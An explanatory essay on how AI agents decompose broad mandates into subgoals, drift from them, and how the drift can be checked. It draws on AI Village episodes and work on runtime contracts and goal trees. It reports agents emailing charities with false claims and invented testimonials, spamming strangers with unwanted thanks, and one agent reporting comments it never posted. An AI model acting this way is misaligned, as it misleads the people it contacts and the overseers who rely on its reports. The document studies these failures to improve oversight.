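Debate may also be better at exposing omissions than at checking long chains of reasoning. If the agent claims that no other use of the money would prevent more deaths, an opponent needs only one counterexample. The opponent might point out that the plan ignores smoking, which the foundation could confirm in a minute. Estimating how many deaths a smoking campaign would prevent would take longer, but the foundation would at least know to ask for that estimate.

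Whether an omission is a mistake sometimes also depends on what the principal values. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research, which includes judging whether it is broad enough, among the tasks that people find hard to supervise. Even a good opponent can't settle whether pancreatic cancer should get a share of the money, because that depends on the foundation's priorities.

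## How a subgoal comes to replace the goal

An agent can start with a sensible list of subgoals and still go wrong later if it begins to treat one of them as the goal itself. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this goal drift and notes that each action may look reasonable by itself. In one of its examples, an agent assigned to verify answers puts its own aim of accepting only answers that are beyond doubt ahead of the team's task.

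The most detailed public record of such cases comes from the AI Village, which the research group AI Digest has run since April 2025. Language models from several companies each get a computer, internet access and an email account, and they share a group chat. The organisers set a new goal every one to four weeks and mostly leave the agents alone. AI Village's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026) describes the events as existence proofs, which show that a behaviour can happen but not how often it does. Only one copy of each model takes part, so a bad habit may come from the model or just from that copy's stored memory.

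### From global poverty to two missing spaces

On 20 October 2025, the organisers told the agents to "reduce global poverty as much as you can" and to focus on nothing else. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) describes what the agents did over the next two weeks.

OpenAI's GPT-5 soon set up a spreadsheet of government benefits, such as food assistance in the United States and Brazil's Bolsa Família. The agents turned the spreadsheet into machine-readable rules and built a website that would tell people which of 12 programmes they might qualify for. They then spent most of their time trying to get it online. A link to a document about Brazil kept failing, and they kept repairing it.

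At the start of the second week, Adam Binksmith, one of the organisers, pointed out that the agents had spent a whole day checking the same broken page. He gave them five more days and suggested they divide the work. Claude Opus 4.1 then built another screener, which worked and covered six countries. The agents planned to advertise it on Reddit, but Reddit blocked their computers and no human helper was available to post for them.

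On 28 October Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro declared that the team was in a "Sunk Cost Trap" and ordered a switch to email. By the end of the day the agents had written to more than 50 charities about the screener. Nobody showed interest, so they sent follow-ups marked "TODAY ONLY".

The agents spent the last day trying to add two missing spaces of indentation to a line in the file that controlled how GitHub, a site for storing code, published their website. GitHub's editor didn't save the correction, and the agents couldn't send it another way because the access codes they needed lost characters when copied. Seven attempts failed before the deadline, and as far as anyone knows, no poor person ever used the screener.

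The agents had a reason for each task. They repaired the file to publish the site, wrote to charities to find users for it, and wanted users because some of them might claim money they were missing out on. But the plan could reduce poverty only if every step worked. The agents worked hardest on the most immediate steps and never found out whether any charity wanted a screener.

### Whether anyone considered an alternative

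In AI Digest's narrative, no agent compares the screener with other ways of reducing poverty or asks the organisers what they meant. Gemini proposed a "collaborative research phase", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought about "leverage points" such as educational resources, but the work on benefits began almost immediately. The agents asked for a lot of help, but only with technical matters, such as finding someone to post on Reddit. As in the controlled tests of asking for clarification, the agents seem not to have questioned the meaning of a broad goal that sounded complete.

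The narrative can't prove that nobody considered an alternative, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies. At least one claim looks wrong. It says that the charity Heifer International, which declined the agents' request, had reviewed the screener. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025), Heifer said only that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. The claim of a review originated with Sonnet 4.5 during the campaign, and the model repeated it in its later summary.

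An agent may also have weighed other options in reasoning that the summary omits. Researchers could check this, since they can download more than a year of the agents' records (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*, 2026).

### Choosing a subgoal because it is feasible

The agents knew how to build websites and had no money to give away, so a website was an understandable choice. A subgoal that an agent can't achieve does no good, so the agent should consider feasibility, but it is a mistake to consider little else.

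Suppose the foundation's agent is choosing between two projects for its cancer mandate. It has a 95% chance of finishing a website that lists screening clinics, which would avert one death. It has a 10% chance of persuading a health ministry to allow self-sampling, which would avert 200 deaths. The website would avert 0.95 deaths in expectation and the self-sampling project 20, but an agent that picks the project it is most likely to finish will build the website.

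The Village agents could have run another fundraiser. Earlier that year the Village had raised almost $2,000 for charity, and three of the agents from that campaign (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also worked on the poverty goal. The agents' email list included GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty, but they pitched their screener to it instead of raising money for it. A second fundraiser might have failed too, but even $100 would have achieved more than the screener is known to have done.

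### Measuring activity in place of effect

The mandate for the poverty goal might be to blame, because the organisers had not defined success. They were much clearer in December 2025, when the goal was to do random acts of kindness. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), they told the ten agents in their opening message that an act would count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it, and urged them to try many different things.

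The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to strangers and counted how many they had sent. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs one case from the Village's logs. Claude Opus 4.5 found the email address of Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, in the public record of a code change, and wrote him six paragraphs of thanks. It declared the act of kindness complete once Gmail had confirmed that the message was sent and the number of emails in its "Sent" folder had risen from 58 to 59.

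By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts, and AI Digest mentions one confirmed warm reply, from a business that repairs chairs. Pike was furious. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, answered "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people is not kindness. The next day the organisers banned unsolicited email, and Binksmith, replying to Willison, said they probably should have done this during the poverty goal.

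So a clear measure of success in the mandate doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. An agent can send an email and confirm within minutes that it was sent, but it has to wait for a stranger's gratitude, which may never come. For the same reason, the foundation's agent would be tempted to count test kits instead of averted deaths.

### What the agents' memories preserve

The agents are unlikely to have simply forgotten their goal. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that every session begins with a prompt that includes the current goal and the agent's own memory file. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the file, and it condenses the file when it gets too long.

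This process tends to keep the conclusions but lose the reasons and doubts behind them. The next morning, the agent can therefore read "Promote the screener" as a settled task, with no record of why it seemed a good idea or what would have made it a mistake.

The same thing happened with Heifer's refusal. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but that its reply was "social proof" of the tool's value. The agents recorded this in memory as something to mention in future emails. By the end of the campaign, they were telling charities that Heifer's teams used the screener to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Opus 4.1 had received a refusal from Heifer, and its memory contained both that refusal and the claim of social proof.

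Tekofsky counts about 300 emails that Claude agents tried to send while pursuing the poverty goal and the next one, creating a popular daily puzzle game. Most contained false statements, including invented testimonials for the game. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. That casts doubt on the narrative's figure of more than 50 charities contacted.

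Tekofsky found no sign in the agents' reasoning that they meant to deceive anyone with these emails. But the claims probably helped keep the agents working on the subgoal, because a team that believes a large charity is using its tool has little reason to look for a better approach.

Controlled experiments provide some evidence that drift can pass from one stretch of work to the next. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put models in a simulated stock-trading job with a clear instruction and two possible goals at each step. Newer models resisted drift in the original version of the test but often drifted when they inherited a context that pushed them toward it. The choices were much simpler than those in a mandate like "reduce global poverty", so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be there.

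### Sunk cost

Sunk cost is effort already spent, which can make an agent reluctant to change course. The agents had discussed it at length only weeks earlier, when they coached one another out of "sunk cost traps", according to the AI Digest timeline of goals.

On 28 October, Gemini used the phrase about the Reddit campaign, which Reddit had already made impossible. The agents changed how they advertised the screener but did not reconsider the screener itself. A stopping rule helps only if the agent applies it at the right level, which here was the choice of subgoal.

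Keeping the screener was still defensible at that point, since it was finished and an email takes little effort. The last day's work is harder to defend, because a working version had been online since 27 October and correcting the file would not have made any charity reply.

Even so, the agents may have worked on the file because it was the clearest task available, rather than because of sunk cost. An error message gives an agent an obvious next action, which a goal as broad as "reduce global poverty" doesn't. The agents might have done the same if they had invested nothing in the file.

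### Poor decomposition or poor execution

The agents misread links, lost characters when copying and ran into sites that block automated visitors. Many of their troubles were of this kind and had nothing to do with how they divided the goal. One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to ask whether the goal would have been better served if the task had gone perfectly.

| What happened | If the task had gone perfectly | Main fault |
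|---|---|---|
| Reddit blocked the agents | Some people might have found the screener and claimed a benefit | Execution |
| Emails went to invented addresses | More charities would have read about the screener, along with false claims about it | Execution, and honesty |
| The agents couldn't add two spaces to a file | The file would have been correct, and the screener would still have had no users | Choice of subgoal |
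| The agents thanked strangers by email | It did go as planned, and several recipients complained | Measure of success |

Models have become better at execution, which should make the problem fade if poor execution is its only cause. According to the organisers' review, o3 regularly abandoned its goals for spreadsheets, while GPT-5.2 had not done this. The organisers also found that models from late 2025 stayed on task longer, but often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks.

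The Village's two charity campaigns show that agents can produce a lot of work without raising much money. In spring 2025 the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, they spent so much time on documents and progress trackers that the organisers had to urge them to do something else. In 2026, more capable agents raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders, though AI Digest counts 29 campaign pages, two videos and two games among their work. For weeks they also believed they had beaten the previous year's total, because they thought it was $232.

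Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience, since people watching the agents had been the main source of donations in 2025. People could no longer join the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer a novelty, so the drop doesn't mean that the newer models were worse at fundraising. But the agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, who were unlikely to donate. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

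### Newer models with broad goals

From July to November 2026 the organisers gave each agent its own goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6's was to "maximize animal wellbeing in the world", which is about as broad as the poverty mandate. The agent built a website about animal welfare and kept adding pages. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* quotes its early admission that "page count alone doesn't translate into improved animal welfare". It then wrote about 120,000 more pages, for a total of 122,729. In August it discovered that Bing had indexed only about 0.14% of the site.

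The agent's execution was excellent, at least in quantity, but it had decomposed the goal poorly. A more capable agent with the wrong subgoal just produces more of the wrong thing. The agent was also aware of the problem, since it had stated it itself.

A reminder from the organisers didn't fix the problem either. On 12 August Binksmith asked every agent to check whether its work served its goal, and AI Digest reports that many did correct themselves. But Sonnet 4.6's site passed 66,600 pages in mid-September and had nearly doubled in size by early November.

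The Village's rules may be partly to blame. After the complaints about spam, agents needed approval to contact strangers, and Sonnet 4.6 said this limited its outreach to welfare organisations. For part of the summer, an automatic system also prompted agents that seemed idle. An agent that can't contact strangers without approval and is prompted when it stops will probably publish pages.

Another agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, had the goal of building relationships with agents outside the Village, and awarded itself points for them. According to AI Digest, its score fell from 98 to about 30 after Claude Opus 4.8 checked seven comments DeepSeek had reported making and found that none had been posted. DeepSeek did useful work when others gave it small tasks with results they could check.

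Agents did better when the goal named a concrete result. In June 2026 a team of agents had to organise an event in San Francisco. AI Digest (2026) reports that the event took place with 15 guests, although more than 70 people had signed up. An experienced human organiser signed the venue contract and did the shopping, so the agents were not solely responsible for the result.

Claude Opus 5 also produced results in bulk after a person reassigned it from word puzzles to mathematics. It disproved about 480 conjectures in four months and corrected errors that other agents found when they reran its checks. Keeping a running count did little harm because every valid disproof was a result in its own right. A web page about animals, however, is worth something only if somebody reads it and treats an animal better. Most of what the foundation's agent could count, such as kits posted and meetings held,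 similarly depends on what people do afterwards.

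## Checking that the subgoals match what the principal meant

The Village agents had a reason for every task, so an agent's explanation is weak evidence that a subgoal still serves the mandate. Someone has to compare the subgoals with the mandate. Software engineers have a similar problem, because a program can meet its specification and still not do what the customer wanted.

### Four conditions for a sound split

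Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for and what each part of it must do. One of its methods, KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), splits a goal until each subgoal is the job of a single person, device or program. Van Lamsweerde's *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* gives three conditions for correctly splitting a goal G into subgoals G₁ to Gₙ, shown in the first three rows of the table. The fourth row adds the part of refinement that concerns means. In that row, F is anything the mandate forbids.

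| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊨ G | If the agent achieves every subgoal, it achieves the goal |
| Consistency | G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊭ false | The agent can achieve all the subgoals together |
| Minimality | For each subgoal, the others and Dom ⊭ G | No subgoal is superfluous |
| Permitted means | G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊨ not F, for every F | No way of achieving the subgoals involves anything forbidden |

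Dom stands for facts about the domain, such as how many nurses a region has. The symbol ⊨ means "implies", and ⊭ means "does not imply".

Van Lamsweerde illustrates completeness with a train that has to move from one block of track to the next. The split has two subgoals: the signal eventually changes to "go", and a train with a "go" signal moves on. A program that searched for a counterexample found one in which the train goes back to the previous block, so the split needs a third subgoal, that the train waits where it is until the signal changes.

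The program looks for a situation in which the agent achieves all the subgoals but not the goal. An agent can look for such a counterexample by reasoning in words before it adopts a way of splitting the goal. Not finding one is only weak evidence that the split is correct. Even the program can't show that a split has no errors, because it searches only sequences up to a fixed length.

### Repairing a flawed split

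These conditions don't apply to "Reduce deaths from cancer as much as you can" as it stands. Van Lamsweerde applies them only to goals that aren't soft, and calls a goal soft if nobody can clearly establish whether it has been met. Before using them, the agent needs a definite target that the foundation accepts.

Suppose they agree that the agent should prevent at least 300 cancer deaths in one region over twenty years, and that nobody may be tested without consent. The region has 30 nurses, and the agent knows of three useful programmes. All figures in this example are invented.

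| Programme | Nurses needed in the first year | Deaths averted if everyone takes part |
|---|---|---|
| HPV tests for women aged 30 to 49, and treatment of any lesions | 20 | 80 |
| Bowel tests for adults aged 50 to 74, and removal of any polyps | 15 | 90 |
| A campaign that halves smoking | 0 | 200 |

The agent's first split has these subgoals:

- test every woman aged 30 to 49 for HPV this year
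- test every adult aged 50 to 74 for bowel cancer this year, and remove any polyps
- publish a website that lists the region's clinics

**Consistency.** The two testing programmes need 35 nurses this year and the region has 30, so the agent can't achieve both. It should fix this first, because contradictory subgoals logically imply every statement, including that the agent averts 300 deaths. A program that checked only completeness would therefore approve the split. Moving the bowel tests to next year resolves the conflict.

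The split is incomplete. It averts only 90 deaths because nobody treats the women found to have a lesion after an HPV test. Adding treatment brings the total to 170, and adding the smoking campaign as well brings it to 370.

**Permitted means.** Meeting the subgoal "test every woman" would require testing women who refuse. The agent should instead offer every woman a test and test those who accept. If 80% accept, the two testing programmes avert 64 and 72 deaths instead of 80 and 90, and the total falls to 336. The agent has to check completeness again after this change, and finds that the total is still enough.

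To check minimality, the agent removes each subgoal in turn. Without the website the total is still 336, so the agent can drop it. Without the HPV programme the total would be 272, without the bowel programme 264, and without the campaign 136, so the agent needs all three.

Applying the minimality condition can also remove things that the foundation wants. The plan would avert 300 deaths even without the consent rule, so checking the plan against that target alone would make the rule look unnecessary. The agent therefore has to count the foundation's prohibitions as part of the goal.

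The condition also suits a fixed target better than a mandate to do as much as possible. If the smoking campaign averted 250 deaths instead of 200, the region would pass 300 without the HPV programme, and minimality would require cutting that programme even though it saves 64 lives. For a mandate like the foundation's, a better test is whether each subgoal adds enough to justify its cost.

### When the facts behind a split are wrong

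A split can meet all four conditions and still fail if Dom contains a mistake. Van Lamsweerde gives a simplified account of an aircraft accident at Warsaw airport. The control software was supposed to enable reverse thrust, which slows the aircraft, once the aircraft was moving along the runway. The software couldn't observe this directly, so it checked whether the wheels were turning. But on a wet runway, an aircraft can slide without its wheels turning properly.

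KAOS has a standard pattern for such substitutions. When the software can't observe what matters, engineers give it something it can observe instead. They also add a separate subgoal that the two must always agree, and someone has to make sure they do.

The foundation's agent would need this pattern often. It can't observe an averted death, so it might count treated lesions instead. Following the pattern, it would write down "treated lesions are a reliable guide to averted deaths" as a subgoal and find an epidemiologist to check it. The Village agents who counted sent emails as acts of kindness made a similar substitution, but nobody had the job of checking it.

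Van Lamsweerde also recommends looking for obstacles, which are conditions that would prevent a subgoal from being achieved. For each lowest-level subgoal, the engineer assumes it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. The engineer then judges how likely and serious each cause is, and changes the plan to deal with the ones that matter. If the subgoal is that 80% of women accept a test, the causes might include leaflets in the wrong language or kits that arrive during the harvest.

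The obstacles are likely to be worst for subgoals that depend on other people. KAOS calls a subgoal a requirement if the software is responsible for it, and an expectation if someone or something outside the software is. The software can't enforce expectations. In the cancer mandate, most of the important subgoals are expectations, because they depend on women returning their kits and smokers quitting.

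### Telling refinement from drift

When an agent replaces one subgoal with another, it may be refining its plan or drifting from the mandate. The similarity between the two subgoals is a poor guide to which is happening. An agent that switches from mailing test kits to hiring a boat may have learned that some villages have no road. An agent that adds another page to its website has hardly changed its work, but the page may do nothing for the mandate.

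*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task alignment from action alignment. An agent has task alignment if it is pursuing an objective that its user authorised, and action alignment if each of its actions serves that objective. Both depend on context, since the same database query might be a routine stock check or a breach of privacy, depending on who wanted it and why.

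The agent therefore has to compare its work with the original mandate, not just with its current subgoal. The Village agents' attempts to add two missing spaces to a file would have passed a check against their subgoal of publishing a website but failed one against the mandate to reduce poverty.

Exact refinements are safe to chain. If the lowest subgoals imply the ones above them, and those imply the mandate, then the lowest subgoals imply the mandate too. With approximate refinements, small losses compound. If each of ten refinements keeps 95% of the plan's expected benefit, each one looks harmless, but only about 60% of the benefit is left at the end (0.95¹⁰).

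### A contract that limits the agent's subgoals

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) turns this comparison into a program that runs while the agent works. The principal first approves a contract that specifies which sequences of actions the agent may take, which situations must never arise, what must be true at the end, which resources the agent may use and which duties it must perform. The contract is in a structured format that a program can check, and the agent's explanations in ordinary language do not affect the check.

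The agent then has to submit every change to its goals, including any new subgoal, replacement goal or task for another agent, to an outside checker. It must show that the change allows no actions or resources beyond what the parent goal allowed, keeps all duties not yet performed, and would still achieve the parent goal. The checker gives one of four answers.

| Answer | When the checker gives it |
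|---|---|
| Allow | The change stays within the contract |
| Deny | The change definitely breaks the contract |
| Indeterminate | The checker can't tell, for example because an observation is missing or the plan is too large |
| Reauthorize | The rules or relevant facts have changed since the agent prepared its evidence |

The agent can go ahead only if the checker answers "allow". The checker also examines each action that affects the outside world just before the agent takes it, in case something has changed since the subgoal was approved.

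Zhu and Wang's main example is an agent that has to diagnose a failed software deployment. The agent may select an unreviewed version of the software, and it may send customers' traffic to the version it selects. Doing both would have customers using unreviewed code, so the contract forbids the combination unless a review comes first.

| Plan | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Select the unreviewed version, record a review, send the traffic | Allow |
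| Drifted | Select the unreviewed version, send the traffic | Deny |

A list of permitted actions can't distinguish these plans, because both end with the same permitted step. In the drifted plan, the agent has also replaced its original condition for success with "production responds", which is easier to meet. The checker rejects that replacement before the agent can send any traffic.

The foundation could use the same kind of rule. Its contract might let the agent collect the addresses of women who tested positive and publish a map of the programme's results, but forbid it from showing those addresses on any map.

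Two subgoals that are acceptable separately may cause trouble together. Before the agent can pursue both at once, the checker examines every possible order of their steps. Two chains of five steps can interleave in 252 ways, but three such chains can interleave in 756,756 ways, far above the checker's limit of 4,096. Fixing the order of some steps reduces the number. If it is still over the limit, the checker returns "indeterminate", and the agent has to simplify its plan.

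### How well the contract worked in tests

Zhu and Wang wrote 48 pairs of cases. In each pair, the agent has the same contract and tools, but one case stays within the contract and the other drifts outside it. Their checker and the simpler ones they compared it with all let the 48 cases within the contract finish, but they differed greatly on the drifted ones.

| What the checker examines | Drifted cases stopped in time | Cases that reached a forbidden situation |
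|---|---|---|
| Whether each action is on a permitted list | 4 | 33 |
| Whether each action fits the stated purpose of its step | 9 | 33 |
| The situation at the end | 4 | 33 |
| All past actions and the whole remaining plan | 37 | 0 |
| Every change to the goals, as well as every action | **48** | **0** |

Of the 48 drifted cases, the full checker denied 43 and sent 5 back for reauthorisation. Inspecting the final situation revealed all 33 violations, but only after they had happened.

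In the fourth row, a checker that knew the history and the whole remaining plan prevented every forbidden situation, so checking changes to the goals made no difference on that measure. But the checker let 11 drifted cases through. In five the agent had widened its access to resources, in five it relied on out-of-date approval, and in one it combined subgoals without the necessary evidence. These violations matter for a long mandate because an agent might avoid forbidden situations today while gaining access it was never supposed to have.

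The perfect score mainly shows that the checker works as designed, not how well it would do with real agents. Zhu and Wang designed the test cases themselves, and the 96 cases have only 25 distinct structures. No language model wrote the plans, so the results don't measure how often agents drift or whether they could produce the required evidence. The checker is fast, taking a median of 84 microseconds to check a change to the goals.

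The method works only in a finite, structured domain, where someone has listed the possible actions and their effects. The foundation could describe budgets, consent, contracts and access to patient data in these terms, but it could hardly list every way to persuade people to stop smoking.

Staying within a contract also doesn't guarantee progress. Zhu and Wang prove that the agent can't properly declare the whole task finished unless the contract's final condition is true, but they don't prove that it will ever finish.

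For a broad mandate, the method's most serious limit is that it does not check whether the contract captures what the principal meant. If the foundation approves a contract that leaves out smoking, the checker will enforce the contract as written.

### Checking coverage and overlap in ordinary language

People and language models can check a split that is too loosely worded for a logic program. KAOS can help them too by giving them a tree of goals to work on. *QUARE* (2026) arranges requirements negotiated by several AI agents into one KAOS tree. It merges goals with nearly the same meaning and forbids cycles, in which a goal would depend on its own subgoals. *ArgRE* (2026) uses KAOS for a similar purpose because the links between goals allow automatic consistency checks.

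Merging similar subgoals can drop part of a bundled goal. "Screen women in the northern district" and "Screen women in the southern district" differ by only one word, and a program that merged them as duplicates would drop half of the work.

*Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid split as one whose subgoals cover the whole goal, do not overlap, and are atomic, meaning each can be evaluated independently. The system it describes asks the user clarifying questions until it can write such a list. It then scores how well a set of training data supports each subgoal, to find gaps before anyone trains a model on the data.

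A reviewer should look at each part of a plan separately because an average can hide a weak part. Suppose a screening plan scores 0.9 for testing, 0.9 for laboratory work and 0.1 for treatment. The average of 0.63 looks passable, but the plan would save very few lives because every step is necessary. For a plan like this, the reviewer should report the lowest score.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested the scoring by removing data that supported particular subgoals. The scores for those subgoals fell by 25.6% on average, and the scores for the others fell by 2.1%. But they wrote the subgoals for these tests themselves, so the result is better evidence for the scoring than for the way the system splits goals.

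The rule against overlap is also hard to apply to cancer. Smoking causes cancers of several organs, so a split by organ would either repeat tobacco control under several subgoals or put it under lung cancer and ignore its other benefits. The agent can avoid this by putting each piece of work under only one subgoal, while allowing it to help against several cancers.

### Why vague splits score well

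*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed scoring guide. Its system uses recordings of people working at computers to reconstruct the goals and subgoals behind the work. Every recorded activity must belong to exactly one of the lowest-level subgoals. Judges score from 1 to 5 how well the subgoals cover the main phases of the task. They also answer yes-or-no questions about each subgoal, such as whether the smaller subgoals under it together advance it.

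The table compares three ways of splitting a goal. The last column gives the share of subgoals that GPT-5.5 judged to advance the parent goal.

| Method | Average number of subgoals per recording | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes the whole structure at once | 3.8 | 97.3% |
| A model works out goals and procedures together | 8.6 | 99.1% |
| The full system works them out separately, then reconciles them | 19.5 | 92.6% |

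The full system has the lowest pass rate but produces by far the most subgoals. Jiang and colleagues explain that coarse subgoals face easier tests. An agent could exploit this by splitting the cancer mandate into "prevent cancer" and "treat cancer", which cover nearly everything, barely overlap and both advance the goal, but are too broad for anyone to start work on. A scoring guide therefore also needs a question about whether each subgoal is specific enough to act on, which Jiang and colleagues include in theirs.

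The judges can also disagree. Two people who scored the same 20 recordings gave the same answer to 85% of the yes-or-no questions. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only moderate at 0.48, although kappa tends to be low when nearly all the answers are "yes", as many were here. AI judges differed too. For the simplest baseline, GPT-5.5 rated 65.7% of the subgoals coherent, while Claude Sonnet 5 rated 93.2% coherent.

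Reviewers with little time should start at the top of the tree. When a parent goal had the wrong scope, 83% of its subgoals failed their checks, compared with 24% otherwise.

These judges could compare the subgoals with a recording of what the person did. The foundation's reviewers would have no such recording for a plan covering the next twenty years, so they could only compare the plan with the mandate and with what they know about cancer.

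### Guessing the intent before seeing the split

A reviewer who has just read a plausible plan may find it hard to imagine that the principal wanted anything else. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took a simple precaution against this in *TerminalWorld*. Their system turns recordings of software developers at work into test tasks for AI agents, and they wanted to know whether the tasks kept the developers' original intent.

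Three members of the team audited 150 of the system's 1,530 tasks. For each task, the auditor first read only the recording, with its title and description, and wrote one sentence about what the developer wanted. The auditor then looked at the task and judged it faithful, drifted or unrelated.

| Auditor | Faithful | Drifted | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 135 | 14 | 1 |
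| 3 | 133 | 15 | 2 |
| Majority | **136 (90.7%)** | 14 | 0 |

Each pair of auditors agreed on 93% to 95% of the tasks, and the kappa for all three was 0.67. With 150 tasks, the true share of faithful tasks could plausibly be between about 85% and 94%. The auditors had helped build the system, so they may have been generous. They were also guessing what the developers wanted, so their agreement doesn't prove that the developers would have agreed with them.

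The drifted tasks had three main faults:

- The main goal was missing and only a secondary step survived.
- The task treated an intermediate step or a side effect as the goal.
- The task imitated the real work without requiring anyone to do it.

All of these could happen with the cancer mandate. The agent might publicise a screening programme but drop the screening itself, treat the number of screening kits posted as the goal, or simulate a clinic's schedule without contacting the clinic.

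The foundation could adapt the audit by asking someone who has never seen the mandate to read the agent's current subgoals and write down what purpose they seem to serve. If the person writes "to publish as many web pages about cancer as possible", the agent has probably drifted. Chu and colleagues did not test this version, but it takes only a few minutes and doesn't rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing.

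### The back-brief

Armies have a similar problem, because a subordinate can repeat an order perfectly and still misunderstand its purpose. In a back-brief, the subordinate explains to the commander, after planning, how they intend to carry out the mission. The US Army distinguishes this from a confirmation brief, which the subordinate gives soon after receiving the order to show they understand it.

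An agent that gave only a confirmation brief might tell the foundation, "You want fewer people to die of cancer." The foundation would agree, and neither side would learn anything. A back-brief might say:

"I plan to spend half the money on reducing smoking and the rest on cervical and bowel screening. Most of the benefit will come after 2045. Pancreatic cancer will get nothing, because I know of no programme that would prevent many deaths from it. I am assuming 80% of people will accept a test. I will not campaign for higher taxes unless you tell me to."

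Like any plan submitted for approval, this gives the foundation something specific to reject. A commander can also learn from a back-brief, because a strange plan sometimes means the order was unclear.

A back-brief is less reliable when the principal knows little about the work. A commander has often done the subordinate's job, but the foundation's board has probably never run a screening programme. The board can judge whether the plan serves its purposes, but it will need someone else to judge whether 80% is realistic.

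### What no check of the split can settle

Every check described so far compares the subgoals with a goal. None of them can help if the goal itself isn't settled.

**The principal may not have decided.** If the foundation has never considered whether to favour younger patients, it has no view for the agent to discover. The agent can help it form one by showing it alternative plans. Van Lamsweerde reports in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* that decision-makers find it easiest to get involved when they can compare different ways of splitting a goal and suggest ones that the engineers missed. The agent can also ask why the foundation wants the goal. If the answer is "so that people live longer", that would be a reason to count years of life instead of deaths.

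The agent still has some influence over the answer, because a board that sees two budgets will probably choose one of them. Until the foundation decides, the agent should record the question as open and avoid commitments that would settle it in practice.

**Several principals may disagree.** Zhu and Wang allow only one principal and reject any attempt to combine two contracts. The foundation could face disagreement within its own board, for example if three members ranked the parts of the mandate differently.

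| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prevention | Screening | Treatment |
| B | Screening | Treatment | Prevention |
| C | Treatment | Prevention | Screening |

Two of the three board members prefer prevention to screening, two prefer screening to treatment, and two prefer treatment to prevention. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it means the board as a whole has no consistent ranking for the agent to discover.

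If the agent asked the board to vote on two options at a time, the order of the votes would decide the result. If the board first chose between prevention and screening, treatment would win in the end, but if it first chose between screening and treatment, prevention would win. So the agent could get any result it liked while appearing only to ask questions. The foundation should choose the voting procedure, and the agent should record what each member wanted instead of combining their wishes into a goal that nobody holds.

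**The meaning of the mandate may change as the work goes on.** The agent should separate new facts from new wishes. If only 30% of women return their kits, that is a new fact (a change in Dom), and the agent can look for a better way to reach them under the same goal. If the board learns how many people are treated unnecessarily because of screening, and decides that avoiding this matters as much as preventing deaths, the goal itself has changed.

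The agent should ask the principal about such a change even when it might predict the change correctly, because otherwise the principal can't tell a good prediction from drift. In Zhu and Wang's system, no change to a subgoal can alter the contract. A new contract needs the principal's approval and starts a new task, even if much of the old work carries over.

### When to return for fresh approval

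Zhu and Wang let whoever runs the system choose which changes need the principal's review. In many cases, an automatic check against the current rules and facts is enough.

Van Lamsweerde observes that goals near the top of a tree change less often than the requirements below them, because there are usually several ways to achieve the same goal. This suggests giving the agent freedom at the bottom of the tree and very little at the top. The rules for the cancer mandate might look like this.

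| What has happened | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| It has found a better way to deliver test kits within the same budget and rules | Make the change and record it |
| A fact behind the plan has turned out to be wrong | Recheck the split, and ask if the foundation's approval depended on that fact |
| It wants to add or drop a part of the bundle | Ask |
| It wants to measure success differently | Ask |
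| It needs more money, access or authority than the foundation approved | Ask |
| It is about to do something hard to undo that the approved plan didn't mention | Ask before doing it |
| It can't tell whether a step is allowed | Ask, or choose a step that clearly is |
| The foundation has a new board or new rules | Stop making commitments until the foundation confirms the mandate |

In borderline cases, the agent should still weigh the value of the information against the effort of raising it. A factual error that would shift 1% of the budget may not justify a board meeting, but one that makes the largest programme useless certainly does.

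The agent should add up its changes since the last approval instead of judging each one separately. Suppose the foundation wants to know about any change that moves more than 10% of the budget. An agent that moves 5% of the budget from smoking to screening every month would stay under that limit each time, but after ten months it would have moved half the budget. If the limit applies to the total moved since the last approval, the agent has to go back to the foundation in the third month.
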